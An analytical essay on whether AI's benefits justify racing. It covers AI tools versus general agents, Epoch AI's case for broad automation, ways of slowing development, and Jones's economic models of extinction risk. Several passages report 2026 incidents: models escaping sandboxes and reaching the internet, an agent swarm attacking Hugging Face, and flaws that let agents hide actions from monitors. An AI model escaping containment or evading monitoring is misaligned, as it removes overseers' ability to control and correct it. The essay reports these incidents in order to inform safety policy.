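Drexler accepts that the AI services he proposes would make general agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it. Services might also unintentionally start to behave like an agent when they interact, and criminals could use them to do harm without any agent being involved. Aguirre worries that good enough tools could replace the team of chemists someone would otherwise have to hire to make a new chemical weapon, so he wants strict limits on publishing powerful models that anyone can modify.

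The proponents reply that tools would help with defence too. A Scientist AI could check the plans of other systems, and Drexler's services could monitor for dangerous agents or help researchers learn to control them. Bengio and colleagues would add legal limits and tight security around the Scientist AI itself. It is uncertain whether defence would keep up with attack, especially if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

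Suppose, for illustration, that the tools themselves carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and racing carries a 20% risk. If there were a 30% chance that someone would use the tools to build agents as dangerous as those from racing, the total risk would be about 7%. This route would still be much safer than racing, but most of the remaining risk would come from failing to enforce limits on how the tools are used, rather than from the tools themselves.

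This objection is also weaker than it was in 2019, because companies already build general agents without Drexler's services. Better tools could still make those agents more dangerous or let more people build them.

### Epoch AI's case for broad automation

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will do more economic good by automating ordinary work than by advancing science. From 1988 to 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Epoch AI estimates that private and public research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary work.

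Epoch AI also argues that reasoning is a smaller part of science than it seems. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The rest involve handling tissue samples, using equipment, directing studies and similar work. AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so Epoch AI expects ordinary jobs to be widely automated before research is.

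On these figures, a pure reasoning tool might raise total growth from 1.9% to 2.2% a year. If a scientist spends equal time on each of the 14 tasks and AI does six of them instantly, she can do 1.75 times as much work. If research then contributed 1.75 times as much to growth, its contribution would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 points. After 30 years, output per hour would be about 9% higher than without the tool. That would be useful, but far smaller than the tenfold increase in growth that Epoch AI thinks broad automation might bring.

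People who prefer tools can reply that economic output is a poor measure of what they want from science. A cure for a common cancer could be worth far more to patients and their families than it adds to national income. Epoch AI's argument is about growth, so it is weaker against anyone who cares mainly about health. Epoch AI also accepts that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. With three extra points, output per hour would double in about 15 years instead of 37. But full automation of research would require much more autonomy than Bengio and colleagues want.

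Epoch AI also points out that companies keep only part of the value of their research, so they have a stronger reason to use AI for ordinary work than for research. If so, a race between companies may bring job losses well before it brings cures, although cures are one of the main reasons people give for racing. Governments could correct this by paying for scientific tools directly. Aguirre suggests that American research agencies run a national programme of this kind.

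Broad automation could also come from many specialised systems instead of a single general agent. One could drive trucks, another process insurance claims, and a third pick fruit. Drexler's model would allow all of these, and Aguirre's would too if each stayed narrow enough. However, many jobs include unusual tasks that aren't worth building a separate system for, and people would have to coordinate the systems. A general agent would probably automate more work, sooner and at lower cost.

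### Which benefits need general agents

| Benefit | Need for generality | Need for autonomy | Likely loss without general agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Low for designing molecules, higher for choosing targets | Low | Some research time |
| Mathematics | High | Low | Small, if non-agentic AI can reason as well |
| Energy | Low for most design problems | High in a few narrow tasks | Small, except in construction |
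| Education | High | Low | Small |
| Economic growth | High across the economy as a whole | High | Large |
| Slower ageing | Probably high | Unknown | Anything from nothing to many years |

For drug discovery, premise 4 looks weak. Specialised AI already designs molecules well, and the remaining delay comes mostly from clinical trials. General models may be better at choosing targets, because this requires knowledge from many parts of biology. But a system can suggest a target without being able to act on the suggestion.

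AI for mathematics probably needs to be general but not autonomous. Mathematics is also the field where people can most easily use a system they don't trust, provided it writes its proofs in a form a computer can check.

Some tasks in energy require faster reactions than people have. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss researchers used AI to control the superheated gas inside an experimental fusion reactor, adjusting the magnets thousands of times a second. The system acted without human approval, but it was limited to the reactor, so it would be acceptable under Aguirre's proposal. Specialised AI has been less convincing in the search for new materials. DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023, but two materials scientists who examined a sample found little evidence that the structures were new, credible and useful. Laboratory work, planning rules and grid connections also slow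 progress in energy, and smarter software has a limited effect on these. Autonomous robots that built power stations would help more, but they fall under economic growth.

A good tutor needs to know many subjects and understand a confused question, but it doesn't need to act in the world. The best design may even be one that does less for the student. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them ordinary access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. On a later exam without AI, these students did 17% worse than those who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Education therefore gives very little support to premise 4.

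Premise 4 is much stronger for very fast economic growth. Tools could raise productivity in many jobs, and specialised agents could take over some of them, but growth many times faster than today's probably requires AI that can do most work without people. The gains from growth that fast are also the hardest to share, because most of the income could go to the owners of the machines. Such growth would be a strong reason to build general agents only if governments or owners found a way to spread the gains.

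Slower ageing is the hardest case. Ageing affects many systems in the body at once, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it quickly, so it suits specialised AI much less than protein structure did. A general system that only answered questions might help a great deal by connecting findings from different fields, and agents that ran thousands of laboratory experiments might help more. But Genewein and colleagues caution that even superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

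Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases and radically extending lives would take longer with AI tools than with AGI, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will still benefit. His argument is reasonable if the wait is short but less so if it is long, since many people alive now would die before the benefits arrived.

In the earlier illustration, where AI would prevent 15.5 million deaths a year, a five-year delay led to about as many deaths as one percentage point of extinction risk. So if tools took five years longer than general agents to bring the same benefit, someone who counts only existing people and values every life equally should prefer tools if they cut extinction risk by more than about one percentage point.

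## Whether slower development could bring the same benefits

A general agent that arrives five years late can still do everything it would have done on time, whereas an AI tool may never be able to do all of it. Slowing down therefore gives up only the benefit of having the agent sooner, as long as development eventually resumes and the delay does no other damage. Whether this route counts against premise 4 depends on how much people lose while they wait and how much safer the wait makes them.

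### Three kinds of slowing

People use "slowing down" for three different policies. Developers could stop training new frontier models while everyone makes more use of the existing ones. They could keep training but leave more time between models. Or they could build a powerful system at full speed and then wait before deploying it.

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, finding a cure requires an AI system four generations ahead of today's, and a new generation normally arrives every six months.

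| Policy | Delay to the cure | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training for two years, then resume at the old pace | 2 years | 2 million |
| Leave nine months between generations instead of six | 1 year | 1 million |
| Wait six months before deploying the fourth generation | 6 months | 500,000 |

The policies also differ in what people can use in the meantime. During the halt, nobody gets anything better than today's models. With wider spacing, the next generation arrives only three months late and the one after it six months late, so people get many of the smaller benefits almost on time. The wait before deployment delays only the final system.

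Bostrom favours pausing after a system is built but before it is deployed. Until the system exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress just after the system is built, and thinks a short pause then could be worth more than a longer one earlier. The length he recommends depends on the risks he assumes.

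Delaying a public release reduces the danger only if the developer also restricts what the system does inside the company. In July 2026, while taking a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Holding back a public release would not have prevented that. A developer that delayed the release but used the system freely in its own research would leave much of the danger in place while denying the public the benefits.

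### How much value existing models still hold

People would lose less from a halt in frontier training if they could still get a lot more out of existing models. Suppose 20% of companies use AI and that share rises by six percentage points a year. After a two-year halt, only 32% would be using it, so most companies would still not be using even the models that existed when the halt began. Real adoption may be less steady, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then much faster. The surveys of users showed that wider use did more than better models to raise the total value of AI to American consumers between March and July 2026.

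Companies that do use AI may gain less than they expect, because it often speeds up only part of their work. Besides writing code, for example, a company that makes software has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks.

Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a team's work on a release, and AI makes that part four times as fast. The team can then release only about 43% more. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could release only about 67% more, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Customers may set a further limit, since they have limited time to try new software.

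The gains from AI may therefore depend heavily on how quickly people and organisations can put it to use. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories needed about 40 years from the first power stations to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors. If slow adoption also limits the gains from AI, a halt of a year or two might do ordinary businesses little harm, because they would spend the time learning to use the AI they already had.

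Better models might ease the bottleneck, though. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task correctly only 35% of the time, so somebody has to check everything. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, and a company might hand it the task with only light checking. In the software example, if a better model also doubled the speed of reviewing, testing and planning, releases would rise by 150% instead of 43%. Business spending on AI has grown steeply, which is some evidence that improvements of this kind matter to companies.

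Companies could make some of these improvements without new frontier training, by connecting existing models to their records or building better software for checking the results. But using a model better won't give it abilities it lacks. If training halted, we would seem to lose little in customer service, but we could lose a great deal if the benefit is a treatment for ageing that today's models can't help anyone find.

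### Slow adoption when harm is hard to undo

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a reason to go slowly even when a technology is clearly useful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they model an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster will reveal this at some unknown date, and will do more damage the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

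People in the model become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without one, they should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 8%, and after ten years at under 3%. A sector that waits can use this information before it commits to the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where harm would be smallest, and speed up as confidence grows.

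They also find that if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Waiting a year loses a sector one year's gains at today's level of capability, while adopting might leave it stuck for decades with a technology that keeps getting more powerful. If the yearly harm starts at 1, it adds up to 33 over 20 years if it grows by 5% a year, and 187 if it grows by 20%.

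In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the harm. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but generally isn't enough, since a rate low enough for advertising may be far too low for power grids.

Acemoglu and Lensman study the adoption of a technology rather than its development, but their result is relevant to both. If rapid improvement is a reason to adopt a technology slowly, as they argue, then a halt in improvement is a reason to adopt it faster. Using today's models more widely during a halt in training would therefore be consistent with their argument, at least in sectors where mistakes are easy to reverse.

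The model's account of learning fits AI imperfectly. People in the model learn simply because time passes, but much of what people know about dangerous AI behaviour comes from running AI systems. If nobody used or tested these systems, years without a disaster would reveal very little. Developers also keep replacing old systems with new ones, so a safe record with one generation is weaker evidence about the next. This turnover is a reason to space new systems further apart, because developers would have longer to learn about each one before its successor arrived.

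### What the pauses of 2026 cost and gained

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* says the pause lasted a little more than two weeks, after which OpenAI began releasing that model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited group of users.

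In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

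The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). But 11 days were not enough to establish whether OpenAI's systems were secure. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

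OpenAI's customers seem to have lost little from either pause, since a halt in training doesn't stop them from using existing models. Any loss would come later, if the next models are delayed.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until January, although no incident had prompted the delay, and promised to wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its safety and security. The delay let it assign more staff to security, and they found and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The count alone doesn't show how serious the issues were, since a security issue can be anything from an outdated password to a flaw that lets thieves in.

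Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. It held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, contrasts this with the autumn, when Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The commentary also complains that outsiders can't check when Anthropic originally planned to start training, or whether it really waited. These are good reasons to doubt that the autumn delay was a great sacrifice, and also to think that users lost almost nothing from it.

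It probably also bought very little time. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that delaying one initial training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, then recover much of the lost progress once training starts.

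### An extra year or two

Amodei argued in September that slowing down had become much more useful than it was in 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause for six months. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thinks doing alignment research on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current models as a rich source of evidence about how AI goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

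Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wants to do with the extra time, including more testing, more reliable operations, and more research into what happens inside AI models.

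He doesn't want to halt training, and he expects progress to still seem fast. METR's findings make that expectation plausible. They suggest that AI help was nearly doubling the rate at which Anthropic's models improved, so the company could cut its pace almost in half and still progress as fast as human researchers would alone.

A delay of a year or two would mean many more deaths, but it may still be worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, where AI would prevent 15.5 million deaths a year, the delay would lead to between 15.5 and 31 million more deaths. If every existing life counts equally, that is as bad as raising the risk of extinction by about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. If Amodei is right that the extra time would greatly reduce a risk of even a few per cent, the delay is worth it by this measure. But his claim about the reduction is a judgement. The pauses of 2026 show that developers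 can use a few weeks to repair their security. They are much weaker evidence that a year would be enough to make a superintelligent system reliably follow its developers' intentions, which Lifland expects to take many years.

Anthropic has also committed to far less than a year so far. It is experimenting with a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait is attractive because it slows down the next model without keeping the current one from doctors, scientists or anyone else.

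Lifland and his colleagues estimated how long such waits would delay automation if developers applied them to every improvement from January 2027. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from very uncertain distributions. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, developers would have to wait around seven months each time to delay white-collar automation by one year.

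In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI, so six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver should stop.

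Amodei rejects a halt because he fears authoritarian rivals, hopes for the benefits of AI, and believes that developers can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This question sets aside the fear of rivals. The benefits alone aren't enough to reject such a pause, since they would still come later if it ended. The case against it therefore depends on Amodei's belief that developers can make AI safe without stopping. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

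### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. For example, people might pause too early, find it pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Or they might ignore the call, see no catastrophe follow, and stop listening to those who raised the alarm. The 2023 letter calling for a pause was a partial test of the second worry. Developers did not pause and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. New evidence of danger seems to have mattered more to them than the lack of a catastrophe after the 2023 letter.

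If some developers slow down, work might continue in secret, in less careful companies, or in countries that don't cooperate. Governments have a fair chance of noticing the training of a frontier model, because it currently requires a huge data centre that is difficult to hide or move quickly. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to make models harder to steal or copy. How much rivals would gain by not slowing down matters much more for a long halt than for a wait of a few months. Bostrom fears that a pause might exempt national security and so push AI work into the military, where fewer people could scrutinise it. Evaluators who work inside AI companies would be little help there unless governments also let them see secret projects.

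**The campaign for a slowdown makes rivalry worse** because it draws governments' attention to how important the technology is. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. This looks like the reaction Bostrom feared. However, the United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so greater attention to AI seems to have encouraged some cooperation as well.

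A pause in training could lead to a sudden jump in effective computing power when training resumes. Suppose the computing power used for training normally grows fourfold each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful each year. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. If developers stop training for two years while chip production and research continue, their first new model could use 144 times as much effective computing power as the last one. Safety researchers would have had two extra years but no intermediate models to study, and everyone else would have had no chance to adapt to such models.

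Governments could reduce the jump by making developers resume in stages. If each new model could use at most three times the effective computing power of the last, developers would need five steps to cover the gap and could test the results at each one. Lifland would go further and cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, so that less progress accumulates. Wider spacing between models largely avoids the jump, because training never stops.

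**A pause could become permanent.** The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force 50 years later. Other restrictions have been temporary. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety principles at the Asilomar conference the next year, and most of the work resumed under official guidelines. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made with the technique.

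Even a small chance that a slowdown becomes permanent can make racing the better option. In the earlier table, slower development is worth 855 and racing 800. If slowing down had more than about a 7% chance of turning into a permanent ban, which would be worth 100, racing would have the higher expected value.

The best protection is to decide in advance what would end the pause. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes a similar proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would measure how well their models predict the next piece of text in a fixed sample, agree on a limit, and go beyond it only after reaching a specific milestone in monitoring their systems for safety. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and models began regularly solving long-standing open problems in mathematics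 at around 0.76.

A rule like this ends the pause when developers reach a milestone, rather than on a set date or when a company is satisfied. But scores are hard to compare between developers, because they use different data and split text into pieces differently. The score also misses improvements made after the initial training. If nobody can meet the condition, the pause becomes a permanent ban, so the choice of milestone matters as much as the choice of limit.

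**Rules can add paperwork without adding safety**, which Bostrom calls safety theatre. Outside evaluators are the main safeguard against this, and METR and Redwood's discoveries at OpenAI suggest that such evaluators can find real problems. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

**Enforcement becomes oppressive.** Inspectors could enforce a waiting period for a handful of companies without a police state. A long worldwide halt would be harder to enforce, and the difficulty would grow each year as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model to a third every year, a system that requires 100,000 chips today would require only about 400 in five years. Governments would then have to watch thousands of organisations rather than a few, or restrict research into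 algorithms, which requires little more than a computer and some ideas. Supporters of a long halt have no easy answer, except that it might give researchers enough time to make AI safe before enforcement became impossible.

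## Weighing economic growth against extinction risk

Most of the comparisons so far weigh lives lost through delay against lives lost in a catastrophe. But advanced AI could also make people much richer. So Premise 5, that the benefits outweigh the risk that racing adds, depends partly on how much risk is worth taking for extra income.

The economist Charles Jones built the best-known model of this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He doesn't try to estimate the real danger, and calls his own figures for it "completely made up". His model is useful because it shows which assumptions make a gamble on AI look sensible or reckless.

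### When to stop

In the simple version of the model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. While the AI runs, people get richer quickly, but it might kill everyone. The model uses these symbols:

- c₀ is what an average person consumes in a year today, and c is what she consumes after the AI has run.
- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption while the AI runs.
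- δ is the yearly chance that the AI kills everyone.
- T is the number of years it runs.
- u(c) is utility, meaning how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c. Being dead counts as zero.
- N is the number of people, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts future years.

After T years, consumption has grown to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), where e is about 2.718. To keep the sums simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume c every year for ever, so

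Expected welfare = e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

N and ρ scale the result up or down for every choice of T, so they don't affect which T is best.

Running the AI for one more year adds a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to utility. It pays to continue as long as the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

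u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should run the AI until v(c) equals g/δ and then stop.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. One more year of AI then gives this person an extra $4,000 a year. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, her expected loss is 1% of six times $40,000, or $2,400 a year, so society should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, her expected loss is $4,800, and society shouldn't start.

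### How quickly extra money loses its value

At a 1% risk, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

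With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold (e⁴), which takes 40 years at 10% growth. With γ = 2, the value is 7(c/c₀) − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years to run AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction | Years to run AI at 2% yearly risk |
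|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

People with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk were 1%, but would refuse to run the AI at all if it were 2%. The threshold is about 1.7%, which is 10% divided by six. Nobody can estimate the danger from AI precisely enough to say whether the yearly risk is above or below that threshold, so the one-in-three figure gives little support to racing, even for people who accept log utility.

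The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. By Jones's rule, society should then run AI for about eight years, at a total extinction risk of about 8%.

These results compare running AI with not running it, whereas premise 5 is about the extra risk from racing. Suppose racing brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and a more careful approach brings 8% growth at 0.5%. Both are better than no AI. But racing gives the average American only $800 a year more than the careful approach, and the extra risk costs her $1,200, so racing fails the test.

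### Why infinite wealth is worth little extra risk

Some people expect AI to bring a singularity, in which growth accelerates until consumption becomes practically unlimited. Utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1, so in that case even unlimited consumption would justify only a limited risk of extinction.

With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That is 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times, and it never exceeds 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. If the alternative were today's consumption forever, unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

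Jones's second model is less favourable to AI because consumption also grows by 2% a year without it. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. If AI brought 10% growth instead of a singularity, the acceptable risk would be 4.9%. With γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 2.6% for a singularity and 1.9% for 10% growth.

Log utility has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a wider range of scenarios, including some in which AI takes over and humanity dies out only later. It finds that if the danger can't be removed completely, society may do better not to build such AI. This changes only if utility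 is unlimited, and even then society should pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

The main objection to an upper limit is that new inventions could raise it. Houlden (2024), which extends Jones's work and is also titled *The AI Dilemma*, cites Trammell's point that someone with infinite wealth can live better now than 1,000 years ago because there are better things to buy. Antibiotics, for example, did not exist then. If AI invents equally important goods, economists' usual formulas, which are based on how people use money in today's economy, could greatly understate the benefits. The objection is more convincing for medicine than for most other goods.

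### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model can include better medicine directly. Society chooses once between adopting AI and never adopting it, and all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. In the more hopeful version, AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
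|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than going from 10% growth to infinite consumption, because extra money loses value as people get richer and extra years of life don't. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of mortality, so a life expectancy of 100 years counts as 50 years and one of 200 counts as about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. High risks can be worth taking in Bostrom's models for the same reason, since those models count much longer lives among the gains.

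But the calculation assumes that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality anyway, but 20 years later, the risk worth taking for longer lives drops from 25% to about 8%.

The same assumption also changes how concern for future generations affects the acceptable risk. Without better medicine, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the distant future, because extinction then destroys more of what it values, but with better medicine it can rise above 90%. In a simple example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. This permanently doubles the number of people alive, so someone who counts every year of life equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

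This doesn't contradict Bostrom's earlier argument for accepting long delays to reduce existential risk, because Jones compares having AI now with never having it, rather than with having it later.

The answer also depends on how much one values a larger population. Assuming that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, harsimony finds that the acceptable risk is 52% if every additional person counts fully. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the acceptable risk can be as low as 8%.

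### Why poorer people might accept more risk

A year of life is worth more years of consumption to a rich person than to a poor one. Jones concludes that people with different incomes could rationally disagree about AI even if they agreed on the facts. With γ at 2 and AI that brings 10% growth, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest yearly risk at which AI is worth starting |
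|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the person in the first row should want to start the AI and the other two should want to stop it. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones explains that an extra thousand dollars is much more valuable to a poor person than to a rich one. He suggests that poorer countries might therefore be more willing than the United States to take risks with AI.

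The direction of this effect is plausible, but we can't use the formula to estimate its size for most of the world. With γ at 2, utility is negative when consumption is below about $5,700 a year, which implies that billions of people would be better off dead, and they clearly don't think so. The argument also assumes that a poor person's own consumption would grow by 10% a year, because everyone in the model has the same consumption. If most of the growth went to other people, she would face the same danger for a much smaller gain.

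Jones also suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But their wealth should make them more cautious. Even with log utility, someone who consumes 1,000 times the average values a year of life at about 13 times their annual consumption, and should refuse a 1% yearly risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. If rich founders want to go ahead anyway, they may expect to gain more than other people, or think the danger is smaller.

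### Growth without AI, and the option of pausing

In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI is turned off. Houlden instead lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With almost log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, it isn't worth running at all. The case for running the AI weakens because it now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because people who would have become richer anyway have more to lose. The change matters much less if AI brings 30% growth, because 2% a year is small by comparison.

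Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety work and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. Houlden adds a six-month pause before the AI starts. He assumes that the AI would bring 30% growth and that the pause would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3% in some of his cases and lowers it by around 0.4% in others. He reports gains only when the value of extra money falls slowly as people get richer.

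His finding that more risk-averse people would lose from the pause is hard to reconcile with his assumptions. If γ is 2 and the discount rate is 2%, society would run this AI for about two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2.4%. Removing a tenth of that risk raises the expected value of the future by about 0.24%, while waiting six months lowers it by about 0.05%.

Houlden also lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20% for each year of waiting. He originally found that many risk-averse societies shouldn't pause at all, but he issued a correction in August 2025. His program had sometimes chosen an option that was better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the corrected results include pauses where the original table had none. For example, with γ at 2, a discount rate of 2% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause under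 his assumptions is about 15 years. By then the yearly risk would have fallen to about 0.22%.

That is much longer than the year or two Amodei hopes for, but it depends on the risk falling steadily throughout the pause, and nobody knows whether it would. Houlden warns against taking his numbers too literally, and points out that a pause makes AI safer only if people also invest in safety.

### How much to spend on safety

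Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US income per person. If spending could remove that whole risk, it would be worth paying about 5% of income a year for 20 years. Jones compares this with the COVID pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened.

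Safety spending might not work that well, so Jones's model includes its effectiveness. Each extra dollar reduces what people can consume now but raises their chance of surviving to enjoy the future. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones values the average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

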